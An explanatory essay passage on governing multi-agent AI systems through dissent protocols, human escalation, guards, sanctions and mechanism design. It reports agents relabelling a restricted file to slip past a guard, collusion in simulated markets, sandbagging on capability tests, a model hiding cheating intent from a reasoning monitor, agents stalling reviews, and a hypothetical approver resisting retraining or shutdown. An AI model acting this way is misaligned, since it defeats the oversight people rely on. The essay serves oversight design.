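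These experiments may not apply to agents, which might respond to an argument the same way whoever makes it. But sincere dissent is also useful to the person reading the record. Suppose 2% of software changes are seriously faulty, and agent D, which is free to approve, objects to 40% of the faulty ones and 3% of the sound ones. When D objects, the chance that the change is faulty rises from 2% to about 21%. A devil's advocate is assigned to object to every change, so its objection leaves the chance at 2% unless the argument itself reveals a fault.

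The protocol should record whether an agent was instructed to object. An agent assigned to play devil's advocate can search for problems and add what it finds to the evidence list, but its objection alone shouldn't send a case to a human.

#### Manufactured dissent

Some systems hide where an objection came from. *Investigating LLM-Powered Dissenting Minority Support in Power-Imbalanced Group Decision-Making* (2026) describes an AI system for human groups in which members may be afraid to contradict someone more powerful. The AI generates counterarguments and, in one version, also rephrases members' private objections and presents them as its own. This protects the person who disagrees, but the majority cannot tell whether any member holds the view. A protocol for agents could hide an objection's author from the other agents but record the name in the audit trail, where a human reviewer can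 see it.

Agents may also invent objections because the rules encourage dissent. Mansuri and colleagues found that instructing agents not to withhold dissent makes discussion more useful, but rewarding every objection would give agents a reason to make them up. An agent with a hostile owner could also object repeatedly to delay a competitor's work. Requiring each objection to cite evidence and say what would resolve it makes both tactics harder. Penalising every objection that turns out to be wrong would go too far, because agents that respond to the penalty would also raise fewer justified objections.

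### What disagreement should trigger

Disagreements about facts need a different response from disagreements about values. Agents can be right to converge on a factual question. The test run showed that D was mistaken about the script, so presenting D's claim as a continuing minority view would mislead the reader. More evidence may not settle a disagreement about values, and forcing the agents to agree hides a choice that a human may want to make. All five agents accept that the old table is insecure and that the backup is untested, but they disagree about whether another night with the security hole is worse than a small chance of losing data permanently.

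Even on factual questions, the record of a debate contains some information that a simple vote discards, though the majority is still the better default. *Minority Sentinel* (2026) examined debates in which three agents split two to one on 39.1% of questions. The lone agent was right in 25.5% of those splits, and correcting the majority in all of these cases would have raised accuracy by ten percentage points. A program trained on features of the debates reversed 48 majority decisions, 39 of them correctly, and raised overall accuracy by 1.71 points. Asking a language model to decide when to overrule the majority lowered accuracy.

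#### Sorting cases by reasons and conclusions

In *Consensus is Strategically Insufficient*, Wawer and Chudziak (2026) propose a rule for deciding what to do when agents disagree. Software measures the average similarity of the agents' written reasons across all pairs of agents, then the share of agents that support the most popular decision. Comparing both numbers with thresholds sorts cases into four types, each with its own response.

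To see whether people would also find these types different, Wawer and Chudziak took 600 posts from a collection about hate speech, chosen to cover different levels of disagreement among human raters. Five agents decided whether to keep or remove each post. All ran on the same model, but each agent's instructions emphasised a different concern: harm, context, community norms, free expression or the law.

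| Agents' reasons | Agents' conclusions | Response | Posts | Average human disagreement (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | Same | Decide automatically and keep the different explanations | 118 | 0.351 |
| Similar | Same | Decide automatically | 24 | 0.638 |
| Different | Different | Seek more context or hold another round | 382 | 0.751 |
| Similar | Different | Escalate to a human | 76 | 0.782 |

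The choice between the last two responses depends on why the agents disagree. If they give different reasons, they may have understood the case differently, and more context could resolve that. If they describe the case the same way but reach different conclusions, they are probably weighing the same considerations differently, and a human should decide.

The results support this only in part. People disagreed more about posts that divided the agents, but they disagreed almost as much about one type of divided case as the other (0.751 and 0.782), which is a weak reason to send one type back to the agents and the other to a human. People also disagreed a lot about posts on which the agents agreed for similar reasons, though there were only 24 of these. Under the rule, software would decide these cases without keeping the explanations. Agents built on one model may give similar reasons because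 they share a blind spot, so a firm should check a sample of these cases.

The types caught 84.5% of the posts that people strongly disagreed about, but about six in ten of the posts they flagged were false alarms. A simpler method that used only differences in reasoning caught 91.5%, with slightly more false alarms. Wawer and Chudziak call the check preliminary, and it didn't test whether the four responses lead to better decisions.

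#### Applying the rule to a lone objection

The thresholds determine whether one objection has any effect. In the software review, four of the five agents (80%) approve the change, and all five rely on much the same facts. If the firm counts 80% support as agreement, the software approves the change automatically. If the firm requires more than 80%, the case goes to a human.

Wawer and Chudziak allow other rules to override the four responses. High risk or a legal requirement sends a case to a human even if the agents agree, while a low-risk case can proceed despite disagreement if human review would be costly. The firm in the example has an override for irreversible steps. If any agent objects to one without having been told to, a human must decide. Deleting the old table is irreversible, so D's objection goes to the engineering manager.

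### A protected route to a human

An agent also needs a way to take an objection to a human when the ordinary rules don't send it to one. In July 2026, some of the agents that considered reporting the attack on Hugging Face reasoned that they had no way to do so. Providing a reporting channel doesn't guarantee that agents will use it, but it removes that obstacle.

The US State Department's Dissent Channel gives diplomats such a route. It grew out of disputes over the Vietnam War and lets staff send disagreements about foreign policy directly to the department's leaders. The U.S. Department of State's *Dissent Channel* (1998) sets out the rules:

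- A message needs no supervisor's approval, and an ambassador who receives one must have it sent promptly.
- The Policy Planning Staff passes it to the Secretary of State and other senior officials.
- The sender should get an acknowledgement within two working days and a full reply, normally within 30 to 60.
- Supervisors may not punish the sender or mention the message negatively in a performance review.
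- An inspector general investigates reports of retaliation.

The US State Department's Dissent Channel is reserved for serious policy disagreements that staff can't raise fully or in time by ordinary means. Diplomats sent an average of almost nine messages a year between 1972 and 2017 (Berndt and Holzer, *The State Department Dissent Channel*), few enough for senior officials to read with care.

The Dissent Channel's influence is hard to measure. The Congressional Research Service, in *The U.S. Department of State's "Dissent Channel"* (2017), concluded that the few publicly available messages had rarely changed policy. One apparent exception was a 1992 message about Bosnia, which some people credit with helping bring about the 1995 peace agreement. That message leaked, so publicity may have mattered more than the channel. Berndt and Holzer, who both worked for the department, argue that messages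 have prompted policy reviews and changed timetables. Recent messages are classified, so outsiders can't easily check this.

Formal protection also depends on the people in charge. In 2025, staff used the channel to oppose the dismantling of the US Agency for International Development. One of them later told The Foreign Service Journal (2026) that the Secretary of State had publicly denied the message existed. The U.S. Department of State's manual still mentions the channel. But in *Trust is Gone* (2026), a survey by AFSA, the diplomats' professional association, some respondents described pressure to make their reports fit Washington's political views and said that unwelcome news went unreported.

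A firm can adopt several of the channel's rules for its agents. D could send its objection directly to the engineering manager, and neither the coding agent nor the other reviewers could edit it or hold it back. The manager would have to reply by a fixed deadline. An auditor outside the engineering team would also receive a copy, so nobody could deny that the objection was received.

The final record of the software review might look like this:

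| Part of the record | Entry |
|---|---|
| Proposed change | Copy suppliers' bank details to a new encrypted table tonight, then delete the old table |
| Sealed verdicts | A, B, C and E approve; D rejects |
| Verdicts after discussion | No change |
| Reviewers | Five different models; none instructed to object |
| Agreed facts | The old table is insecure; the change passes its tests; the last successful restore was in March |
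| Settled dispute | D claimed that the script skips some accounts; a test run found none missing, and D withdrew the claim |
| Majority reason | The security hole is a greater risk than a failed backup |
| Minority opinion (D) | Copy the data tonight, but keep the old table until a restore succeeds, because deletion can't be undone |
| Reason for escalation | Uninstructed objection to an irreversible step |
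| Human decision | Engineering manager, 16:40: copy tonight, block all access to the old table, and delete it after a successful restore |
| Next step | Test the restore by Friday and add the result to this record |

From this record, the manager can see that the agents disagree about one step, and that delaying that step while blocking access to the old table deals with both risks. The vote alone would have shown only four approvals and one rejection.

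### The load on human reviewers

If a firm's agents make 10,000 decisions a day and escalate 2% of them, people have to review 200 cases a day. At ten minutes each, that takes about 33 hours. If each person can review carefully for six hours a day, the firm needs six reviewers.

The number of reviewers needed depends heavily on the escalation rule. Wawer and Chudziak's rule would have escalated 76 of their 600 posts, or 12.7%. At that rate, 10,000 decisions a day would require about 211 hours of daily review. Ordinary work should produce fewer escalations, because their sample contained many contested posts. Still, a firm should measure the rate on its own cases before promising that a human will review every serious disagreement.

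Grouping similar cases can save a lot of time. If 40 of the day's 200 cases are about whether to delete data before testing a backup, the manager can decide the question once and turn the answer into a rule. That would save about six and a half hours. Someone should still check that the cases are alike, since one may involve data that the firm is legally required to keep.

#### Reviewers who approve without reading

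If the firm assigns only two people to the 200 cases, they have 3.6 minutes for each. They may start approving whatever the majority recommends, and the log will then contain human approvals that provided no real check. To make this less likely, the software can show reviewers the evidence and the minority opinion, and reveal the vote only after they have entered a decision and a reason.

The firm can also plant changes with known faults among the real ones, and keep them from running even if a reviewer approves them. A reviewer who normally catches 90% of such faults would miss three or more out of five less than 1% of the time, so such a result strongly suggests the reviewer isn't reading the cases. The log can provide simpler evidence, such as a long file approved a few seconds after it was opened. If several reviewers show the same pattern, the firm probably needs to escalate fewer cases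 or employ more people.

#### Deadlock

A protocol that protects disagreement can prevent a decision. Requiring all five agents to agree would let D block the change indefinitely. An even number of reviewers can tie, and a case sent to a human can wait all weekend. The protocol therefore needs a limit on rounds of discussion, a named person who can decide, a substitute if that person is away, and a default action if nobody answers in time.

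The default should depend on which mistake is easier to reverse. For the payment software, keeping the old table for another night and blocking access to it is safer than deleting it. If attackers were already using the security hole and the firm couldn't block access, deleting the table at once might be better. The default also affects how agents can manipulate the process. If delay always stops a change, an agent that opposes the change can block it by prolonging the discussion. If silence counts as approval, an agent that wants a change can submit it when reviewers are away. Software can limit both tactics by starting the countdown to the deadline only when a reviewer is available and by recording which agents asked for more time.

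## Rules, guards and sanctions

The engineering manager's decision protects the suppliers' bank details only if the coding agent leaves the old table alone until the restore succeeds. The firm can tell the agent about the decision and rely on it to comply. The firm can also block the deletion with a guard, which is software outside the model that allows or refuses each proposed action. Or it can let the agent act and penalise it for deleting the table early. A penalty would come too late to save the data, but penalties can deal with violations that no guard could recognise from a single action.

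### Telling the agent or blocking the act

*Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (Abdullah X, 2026), the first study from POLIS, a research programme on rules for AI agents, compared instructions with guards. In each test, a planning agent works for an organisation called Alpha, holds a confidential file and needs a specialist to finish the task. One specialist belongs to Alpha and may see the file. The other belongs to a different organisation, Beta, and may receive the file only if Alpha approves or the file's terms let the agent remove the sensitive parts first.

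The planning agent can take up to six actions. Using the outside specialist is worth 10 points without approval and 9 with it. Staying inside Alpha is worth 10, 8, 5 or 2 points, and the incentive to break the rule grows as that number falls. An ordinary program decides whether each action takes effect and whether it breaks the rule.

The tests combined six kinds of work, four levels of temptation and four kinds of situation into 96 scenarios. Four models each ran every scenario under six arrangements, so each arrangement had 384 runs.

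| Arrangement | Runs with a violation | Runs finished without a violation |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | 46 (12.0%) | 332 (86.5%) |
| Short instruction | 27 (7.0%) | 349 (90.9%) |
| Detailed instruction | 0 | 365 (95.1%) |
| Detailed instruction plus the file's original permission | 7 (1.8%) | 359 (93.5%) |
| Guard that checks the file's current label | 22 (5.7%) | 358 (93.2%) |
| Guard that checks the file's provenance | 0 | 367 (95.6%) |

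Without a rule, no agent sent the file out improperly when keeping it inside earned as many points as sending it out, but 20.8% did when keeping it inside earned only 2 points. A detailed instruction explained that summarising, translating or relabelling a file does not lift its restriction. No agent that received this instruction tried to break the rule.

That result is uncertain. When agents were also given the file's original permission, which should have helped, seven runs ended in violations, and the study doesn't explain why. In a separate test that reworded the same tasks, the violation rate under the detailed instruction rose to 1.7%. Even with no violations in 384 runs, the true rate could still be about 1%, which would mean 100 violations a day at a firm whose agents make 10,000 such decisions daily.

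Telling agents about a limit can also have the side effect of making it a target for a few of them. In another POLIS experiment, four agents shared 100 units of computing power, and no agent could receive credit for a request above 30. Agents that needed less than 30 and were told to maximise the group's welfare asked for exactly 30 in 2 of 256 cases when they didn't know the limit and in 16 of 256 when they did. The count fell to zero when agents were also told to request only what the task needed.

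### Guards that check provenance

All 22 violations under the label-checking guard occurred where an ordinary edit could change a file's label from restricted to allowed although the original restriction still applied. In one run, the model DeepSeek V3.2 noted that the current label ruled out Beta, the more valuable outside specialist. It then relabelled the file and sent it to Beta, and the guard let it through. Nobody had told the agent to look for a loophole, but its instructions did mention that the guard checked the visible label. DeepSeek V3.2 accounted for 18 of the 22 violations, and two of the four models never used this route.

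The provenance-checking guard closes the gap by keeping the permission separate from the label:

1. The system records the file's original restriction in a place that edits cannot reach.
2. When an agent summarises, translates or relabels the file, the restriction stays as it was.
3. Only certain events, such as Alpha's approval, can widen the permission, and the system records those too.
4. When an agent proposes to send the file, the guard consults the original restriction and the recorded events, and ignores the label.

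This guard had zero violations largely because the program that counted them applied the same original restriction as the guard. The agents' behavior after a refusal is more informative. They attempted prohibited actions in 51 runs, and the guard stopped every attempt. In 44 of those runs the agent then found a permitted route and finished the task, while the other seven ended unfinished. The label-checking guard refused an action in 32 runs, but eight of those still ended in a violation, so an agent that keeps working after a refusal may also find a prohibited action that the guard fails to block.

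The detailed instruction and the provenance-checking guard therefore reached the same count in different ways. The instruction worked because the models complied every time, so a firm that changes models would have to test it again. The guard works even when a model doesn't comply, provided that every transfer passes through the guard and agents cannot alter the record it checks. A firm can use both, so that agents attempt fewer violations and the guard catches the rest.

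Agents may also get more useful work done under a precise guard than under a cautious instruction. Abdullah X scored each run by the value of the finished task, minus small deductions for events such as refused actions and approval requests. The average was 7.5 with no rule, 6.8 with the provenance-checking guard and 6.2 with the detailed instruction. The instruction required agents to use Alpha's own specialist whenever one was available, so they probably passed up approved outside work worth 9 points. These averages depend on the deductions Abdullah X chose.

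The study provides little evidence about groups of agents, because one planning agent made all the choices about the file and the specialists completed their tasks automatically. A real group might divide the violation, with one agent relabelling the file and another sending it. Most of the models were also small or older. In a follow-up that tested three larger models on the most tempting cases, the violation rate was 40.3% with no rule and 13.9% with the label-checking guard, but stayed at zero with the detailed instruction and with the provenance-checking guard. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got past the label-checking guard in a quarter of its runs.

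The results also don't show that instructions beat label-checking guards in general. Agents with the detailed instruction had been told that relabelling left the restriction in place, whereas agents facing the guard had only learned which label it checked. Telling both groups the same facts would make the comparison fairer.

### Penalties and the governance graph

A guard blocks individual actions, so it has nothing to block when only a pattern of actions does harm. For example, two selling agents might gradually stop competing for each other's customers over many rounds, though each decision about what to sell is lawful. Pierucci and colleagues designed their framework, Institutional AI, partly for cases like this. It leaves agents free to act but makes harmful patterns unprofitable.

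The framework centers on a *governance graph*, a public map of the standings an agent can have and what moves it between them. In one version, an agent starts as active, and repeated violations move it to warned, then fined, then suspended. Good conduct or the passage of time moves it back. A program called the Oracle looks for violations in public records, and another called the Controller changes the agent's standing. The Controller can make only the moves the graph lists.

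Pierucci and colleagues write the rules in a grammar that Sue Crawford and Elinor Ostrom published in 1995. The table shows one of their market rules in this form.

| Part of the rule | Example |
|---|---|
| Who | Any firm in the market |
| May, must or must not | Must |
| What | Decide independently how much to produce |
| When | The Oracle finds evidence of coordination in public market data |
| Or else | The firm's standing drops from active to warned |

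Crawford and Ostrom call a statement without the "or else" part a norm, and adding that part makes it a rule. Pierucci and colleagues argue that training and prompts give agents only norms.

A designer also has to choose how many standings an agent can have. If the only two are active and suspended, a small pricing anomaly brings the same penalty as a deliberate cartel, and an aggressive agent may decide that breaking the rules is worth an occasional suspension. Adding standings makes penalties more proportionate, but it also adds settings to tune and loopholes that agents could exploit.

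Pierucci and colleagues also claim that a graph makes large groups easier to check, because a hundred agents form 4,950 pairs, any of which might interact badly, while the graph needs checking only once. This overstates how much work the graph avoids. Checking it includes confirming that the penalties exceed what agents can gain from violations, and that gain depends on which agents are present and what they can do together.

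### How large a penalty has to be

Let u be the payoff an agent would get from an action without the institution, and S the penalty for a violation. An agent that violates a rule then receives

u − S

If an agent would gain 10 by breaking the rule, any penalty above 10 makes breaking it a net loss. Pierucci and colleagues' proof requires the penalty S to exceed the largest gain any agent could make by deviating alone. It also assumes that every violation is penalized and that compliant agents are never penalized.

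Neither assumption is realistic. Call the gain g, the chance that a violator pays the penalty p, and the chance that a compliant agent pays it by mistake q. A violator can expect g − pS, and a compliant agent −qS. Compliance pays better only if

S > g / (p − q)

The table applies this to a gain of 10. The last column shows what a compliant agent would lose on average at the minimum penalty.

| Violators punished | Compliant agents punished | Penalty must exceed | Average loss to a compliant agent |
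|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 10 | 0 |
| 50% | 0% | 20 | 0 |
| 50% | 10% | 25 | 2.5 |
| 50% | 40% | 100 | 40 |

If monitoring punishes honest and dishonest agents equally often, no penalty works, however large. Poor monitoring also makes the institution expensive for honest agents, whose owners may then use another institution, so improving detection is usually better than raising fines.

The proof has another gap, because it covers only an agent that deviates while all the others comply. Suppose an agent gains 10 by breaking the rule alone but 30 by joining another agent that is already breaking it. With certain detection and a penalty of 12, a lone violator loses 2 overall, while an agent that joins another violator gains 18. Universal compliance is an equilibrium, meaning that no agent gains by departing from it alone. But universal violation is also an equilibrium, so agents that start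 out colluding have no reason to stop.

Pierucci and colleagues write that sanctions make compliance each agent's dominant strategy, meaning its best choice whatever the others do, but they prove only that compliance is an equilibrium. In this example, compliance would be dominant only if the penalty exceeded 30. Agents that cover for one another could reduce the chance of detection, which would raise the penalty needed.

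### A test in simulated markets

In a companion experiment, Pierucci and colleagues tested a governance graph on AI agents running two competing firms. In every round, each agent decided how much of two products its firm would make. Prices fell as total output rose. The firms could compete in both products, or each could concentrate on a different one, which let both charge more. The agents were told to maximise long-run profit. They could see up to 30 past rounds and kept notes, but could not message each other.

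The researchers compared three arrangements. The first had no rule. The second added a written ban on collusion, on dividing the market and on holding back output to raise prices, and warned that decisions might be monitored. The third used a governance graph that set fines at 35%, 75% or 100% of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. Persistent coordination could lead to suspension, typically for five rounds. Two clean rounds earned a firm a credit that could reduce its fine. Each round, every agent received a notice with both firms' standings and advice on how to recover.

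GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash each played against a copy of itself and against the other two. Every arrangement had 90 runs. To rate collusion from 0 to 4, the researchers measured how far the firms had specialised and how far one firm dominated each product, and compared both with what independent competition would produce.

| Result | No rule | Written ban | Governance graph |
|---|---|---|---|
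| Average collusion rating | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| Runs rated strong or severe (3 or 4) | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
| Runs rated severe (4) | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |
| Average total profit | $79,829 | $76,711 | $66,815 |

The graph reduced collusion in all six pairings. The ban made little difference overall, and the average rating rose from 2.93 to 3.60 with two GPT-5 Mini agents.

The threat of penalties alone was not enough. The Controller issued 303 warnings, 427 fines and 12 suspensions, and 81 of the 90 runs had at least one of these. On average, the first took effect around the fifth round. Agents probably changed their behavior largely because of penalties they or their rivals had already received, which would be a poor way to prevent irreversible harm.

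It is also unclear how much of the effect came from the fines. The notices repeatedly advised firms to diversify across products, while the ban was a fixed text. A comparison with the same notices but no fines would separate the effect of the fines from that of the advice. The Oracle checked for specialisation and market dominance, the same features the researchers used to rate collusion. Agents may have learned to avoid the pattern that triggered fines without competing much harder on price. Lower profits suggest that customers benefited, but fines probably account for part of the drop.

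A detailed instruction in POLIS eliminated attempts to send a file improperly, whereas the written ban on collusion had little effect. The type of violation may explain the difference. Sending a restricted file is one recognisable act, and agents had a permitted alternative. Market division builds up over many rounds of decisions that each look like ordinary profit-seeking, and the ban itself told agents to choose the quantities that maximised their own firm's profit.

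### Penalties for agents that can be copied or replaced

The agents in the market experiment saw their fines in the next prompt and kept notes about what had happened, unlike agents that keep no memory between tasks. They were also told to maximise profit. The sanction condition assumes that an agent weighs the gain and the penalty on the same scale. Agents with other instructions, such as finishing a task whatever the consequences, may not do this.

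An owner can avoid most of a penalty if replacing the punished agent is cheap. Suppose a market fines an agent 30 for a violation that gains its owner 10, which is enough to deter the violation at the error rates of 50% and 10% used above. If the owner can abandon the agent and register a new one for 2, the real penalty is only 2. Pierucci and colleagues cite a 2026 taxonomy by Idowu and colleagues that lists this problem, called identity fluidity, among the open challenges in preventing collusion. A market can respond by taking a deposit larger than the required penalty before an agent starts work, or by billing the owner no matter which of their agents broke the rule.

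If a hundred agents run on the same model with the same instructions, suspending one leaves 99 that are likely to act the same way in the same situation. The firm would do better to treat the violation as evidence about all of them and restrict the whole group until someone has found the cause. Group restrictions would be harsh on human employees, but here they may be the only way to prevent the next violation. They can also halt a lot of honest work if the Oracle was wrong.

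Penalties can also work through training. Pierucci and colleagues propose recording how agents behave under a well-designed graph and training later models on the compliant behaviour, or rewarding models for profit minus penalties. This is risky because the Oracle doesn't detect all misconduct. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, point out that if developers retrain or remove the agents they catch, the remaining misconduct is the kind they miss. They cite experiments in which a model trained against a monitor of its reasoning kept cheating but learned to hide its intent.

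### When nobody knows what an agent is after

To set a penalty above the gain from a violation, a designer has to know the gain, which depends on what the agent is trying to achieve. Bergemann and colleagues study the harder case in which the designer knows neither an agent's aims nor its abilities. They use "aims" to mean whatever consistent pattern an agent's choices follow, so their results don't require agents to have desires. They assume that an agent can hide an ability but cannot fake one it lacks.

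A designer provably loses nothing by considering only arrangements in which agents do best by revealing their aims and abilities truthfully and then doing as recommended. The arrangement must also rule out combined deviations, in which an agent pretends to be weak and then ignores its instructions. This result narrows the search for good rules, but it doesn't guarantee that a good rule exists.

#### When testing an agent first is futile

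Developers often test an agent before deciding what it may do. Suppose a firm wants to set a spending limit for a purchasing agent. The right amount to spend is equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $1,000, and the harm from a wrong amount grows with the square of the error. Without a limit, a weaker type of agent overspends by $100 each time and a more capable type by $300. Under Bergemann and colleagues' formula, the best limits are $900 for the weaker type and $700 for the more capable one.

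The firm can't use those limits, because the more capable agent would do badly on the test on purpose to get the $900 limit. If both types are equally likely, the firm does best by giving both a limit of about $776, so the test doesn't help. If the more capable type has the smaller bias, the test works, because that type earns the higher limit by passing and the less capable type cannot pass.

Bergemann and colleagues prove that, for spending limits and similar caps, testing works as well as full knowledge when bias falls as ability rises, but is futile when bias rises with ability. Many safety policies attach stricter safeguards to more capable models, which gives a model with bad aims a reason to underperform in tests. Nobody knows whether bias will rise or fall with ability in future models, so a developer shouldn't rely on test scores alone to set permissions.

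#### Paying agents to contradict each other

With several agents, the designer can use one agent's report to check another's. Suppose two agents inspect the same supplier, and both want it approved whatever they find. Half of all suppliers are sound. Both agents find good signs at a sound supplier, but at an unsound one, one agent chosen at random finds a good sign and the other finds a bad one. The firm wants to approve only sound suppliers. It cancels out each agent's benefit from approval and pays the agents according to this table, which comes from an example by Bergemann and colleagues.

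| Agent's report | Other agent reports good | Other agent reports bad |
|---|---|---|
| Good | 7/9 | 1/9 |
| Bad | 1 | −1 |

An agent that finds a good sign can expect an honest partner to report good two times in three. It earns 5/9 on average by reporting good and 1/3 by reporting bad. An agent that finds a bad sign knows that its partner found a good one, so it earns 1 by telling the truth and 7/9 by lying. Honest reporting earns more in both cases, even though the firm never learns directly whether the supplier is sound.

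Bergemann and colleagues prove that such a scheme can bring about any feasible behaviour if each type of agent has different expectations about the others. The designer must also know what each type expects and be able to offer rewards as large as necessary at no cost. Such rewards may be possible if they are scores used in training, but not if they are money.

Like the proof by Pierucci and colleagues, this one does not rule out collusion. It shows that honesty is an equilibrium, but not that agents will settle on it. In the supplier example, honest agents earn 2/3 on average, while two agents that always report "good" earn 7/9 each and get every supplier approved. Either could earn more by reporting "bad" instead, so the collusion depends on trust, but copies of one model may predict each other well enough to sustain it. Bergemann and colleagues leave ways of preventing collusion to future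 work.

They also show how to make agents with opposite biases correct each other. If one buyer tends to spend too much and another too little, the designer can bring both very close to the right amount by tying their rewards to the gap between their choices. This works only if the size of one bias reveals the size of the other, which will seldom be true of agents from different developers.

#### How much power to give a monitor

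A firm may use a weaker AI monitor to control a stronger agent. The monitor could approve or reject the agent's work, set limits on it, or set the agent's rewards. More power lets the monitor correct the agent more precisely, but towards the monitor's own aims.

A slightly biased monitor can do more harm than good when the agent is usually trustworthy. In one of Bergemann and colleagues' examples, adapted to the purchasing agent, the monitor always prefers to overspend by $100. The agent either has no bias or overspends by $300, and the monitor can tell which. If the chance of a biased agent is below about 9%, the firm does best to let the monitor only approve or reject. From about 9% to 12%, it should let the monitor set spending limits. Above about 12%, it should let the monitor set the agent's rewards and accept overspending of $100 every time.

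Bergemann and colleagues also construct a set of rewards that makes even a biased monitor report the agent's bias truthfully. If the monitor misreports it, the rewards lead the agent to choose an extreme amount some of the time, and the monitor loses more from this than it could gain by misreporting. In this example, the extreme payment would have to exceed about $1,558, although the right amount is never above $1,000. The proof assumes that the monitor measures the agent's bias perfectly. An honest monitor that underestimated it by $50 would trigger the extreme payment in about 5% of cases, which could do more harm than the overspending.

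#### Rules that have to change

These results assume a designer who fixes the rules once and can list the agents' possible types in advance. Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that their model is static, and Knowledge Problem adds that it leaves open who may change the rules when conditions change. This matters because a fixed penalty can become too small. If the gain from a violation rises from 10 to 15 and the error rates stay the same, the penalty has to exceed 37.5, so a penalty of 26 that used to be large enough no longer is.

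Knowledge Problem points to electricity markets in which household devices bid for power every few minutes. When too many devices draw power at once, the price rises and their demand falls, so the cost of overuse adjusts without anyone setting a new fine. In a year-long trial with more than a hundred households, peak demand fell by 15% to 17%. The approach suits agents that compete for computing power or other shared capacity, where a meter can measure the load each one adds. It works much less well for violations such as a leaked file or a hidden agreement between sellers, because no meter records the harm and someone has to detect the violation before it can be priced.

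## What carries over from human institutions and what does not

Separation of duties, audits and dissent channels began as ways to manage people, and they may depend on traits that agents lack. The best-known argument for dividing power is in James Madison's *The Federalist 51* (1788), a newspaper essay supporting the proposed US Constitution. Madison thought written limits alone would not keep the branches of government apart, and that each branch needed both the power and a reason to restrain the others.

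That argument has four premises: office-holders have interests of their own, those interests are tied to the office, each branch can resist the others, and the branches do not merge. All four are open to doubt when AI agents hold the offices.

### Madison's premises applied to agents

Madison wanted the members of each branch to have as little say as possible in choosing the members of the other branches or setting their pay, so that each branch would have "a will of its own". An agent has no salary, and the closest thing it has to a will is what its training and instructions lead it to pursue. In the payment office, one team may write the instructions for both the drafter and the approver. That team can change what the approver looks for overnight, which gives it more control over the approver than a legislature has over a judge.

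Madison expected officials to defend their branch because their own influence depended on it. "Ambition must be made to counteract ambition," he wrote. A senator who lets the president take over the Senate's powers loses influence herself. By contrast, an AI approver loses nothing if the AI drafter finds a way to pay suppliers without approval, and it may not report the bypass unless its instructions tell it to.

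Giving agents ambitions of their own would be a bad solution. An approver that acted to preserve its powers might stop a drafter from going around it, but it might also resist when the firm narrowed its role, retrained it or switched it off. Madison accepted that other branches would help appoint judges, partly because permanent tenure would soon end the judges' sense of dependence on those who appointed them. A firm, by contrast, needs its approver to stay dependent on people, so that they can replace it as soon as they find a fault.

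Software needs no motive to do some of the work that ambition does in government. Jing's policy gate blocks an unapproved command without gaining anything by it. Where a check requires judgement, the firm can reward a critic for each real fault it finds, but not for keeping its position. People can have the personal stake instead. If the head of audit's bonus depends on how many planted frauds the approver catches, she has a reason to object when the payments team tries to weaken the approver.

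The means to resist carry over best, since software can give an approver a real power to refuse. Madison doubted that this power should be an absolute veto, because an official might lack the firmness to use it on ordinary occasions and might abuse it on extraordinary ones. Agents can fail in both ways, by approving everything or by blocking a competitor's work. The US Constitution lets two-thirds of each house of Congress override a president's veto. In the software review, the rule that sent agent D's objection to the engineering manager is a similar compromise, because it forced a second decision without letting D settle the matter.

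The hardest condition to meet is keeping the branches from merging. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* separates proposing an action from ruling on it, but acknowledges that the separation is worthless if the parts can combine to get around the rules. OpenAI had meant to isolate the July 2026 agents, but they combined anyway. Madison wanted to restrain an overly strong legislature by splitting it into houses elected in different ways and with different "principles of action". For agents, this suggests having different people choose the checkers and using checkers that work in different ways, such as a language model and an ordinary program.

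### When one party holds every branch

Law professors Daryl Levinson and Richard Pildes argued in their 2006 article "Separation of Parties, Not Powers" that American government often does not work as Madison expected. The Law School Magazine's *Legal Paper Makes Waves* summarises their argument. When one party controls both Congress and the presidency, they wrote, loyalty to Congress cannot be relied on to make its members check the president. One party had controlled both more often than not since 1832.

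Levinson and Pildes argued that the courts do not fill the gap, because judges usually uphold presidential actions that Congress has authorised or silently accepted. They concluded that strongly independent judicial review "may be possible only when least necessary".

A single model that drafts, approves and audits payments is like a political party that controls every branch of government. The roles are separate, but whatever makes the drafter likely to make a mistake also makes the approver and the auditor likely to make it. The point about courts also applies if the auditing agent treats a payment as authorised whenever the approver has passed it. The auditor will then find problems mainly in payments the approver has already questioned, which need an auditor least. It should instead compare each payment with the manager's original limit.

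Comparing copies of one model to politicians from one party understates how alike the copies are. Politicians from one party still have different voters, careers and rivals, whereas the copies differ only in what they have been told and shown. Cass Sunstein, another law professor, told the magazine that Levinson and Pildes might have overstated their case in places. He noted that Arlen Specter, a Republican senator, had tried to protect Congress's powers under a Republican president, though without notable success. Elinson (2023) argues in *Intraparty Conflict and the Separation of Powers* that scholars underestimate the constitutional importance of conflicts within parties.

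Those differences can still produce useful checks. Waites's Corroborator caught unsupported claims by a Composer from the same model family because its job was to compare each draft with its sources. A shared model weakens checks that depend on noticing something the maker overlooked more than checks that depend on a document the maker ignored or never saw.

Levinson and Pildes proposed giving the minority party tools for oversight when one party controls the government. A firm could do something similar by adding one agent from another developer that can open any log and send any case to a human, even when the other agents outvote it.

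Rivalry between owners is a less reliable substitute. According to The Constitutionalist's *Separation of Powers?* (2021), politicians who defend their branch only against the other party are not doing what Madison had in mind, even if the parties check each other. Similarly, a supplier's agent will object if the firm pays too little, but it can't be expected to object if the firm pays too much.

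### Copies, replacements and speed

Human institutions punish people who cannot easily change their identity. A builder who cheats customers may lose her licence, face a lawsuit and find that people in the next town have heard what she did. Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli (2026), in *Tempting the Agent*, model what happens when an agent can abandon a damaged identity and start again. The agent's reputation depends on its score and the length of its record, and a better reputation brings more business. At each point the agent can either stay honest, or take some of the money customers have entrusted to it and restart with a poor reputation.

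As an invented example, suppose an agent holds $3,000 of customers' money and can expect $5,000 in future profit if it stays honest. If it steals the money, it can buy a new identity for $50 and expect to earn $1,000 after starting again. Stealing would bring in $3,950 in total, so the agent would earn more by staying honest.

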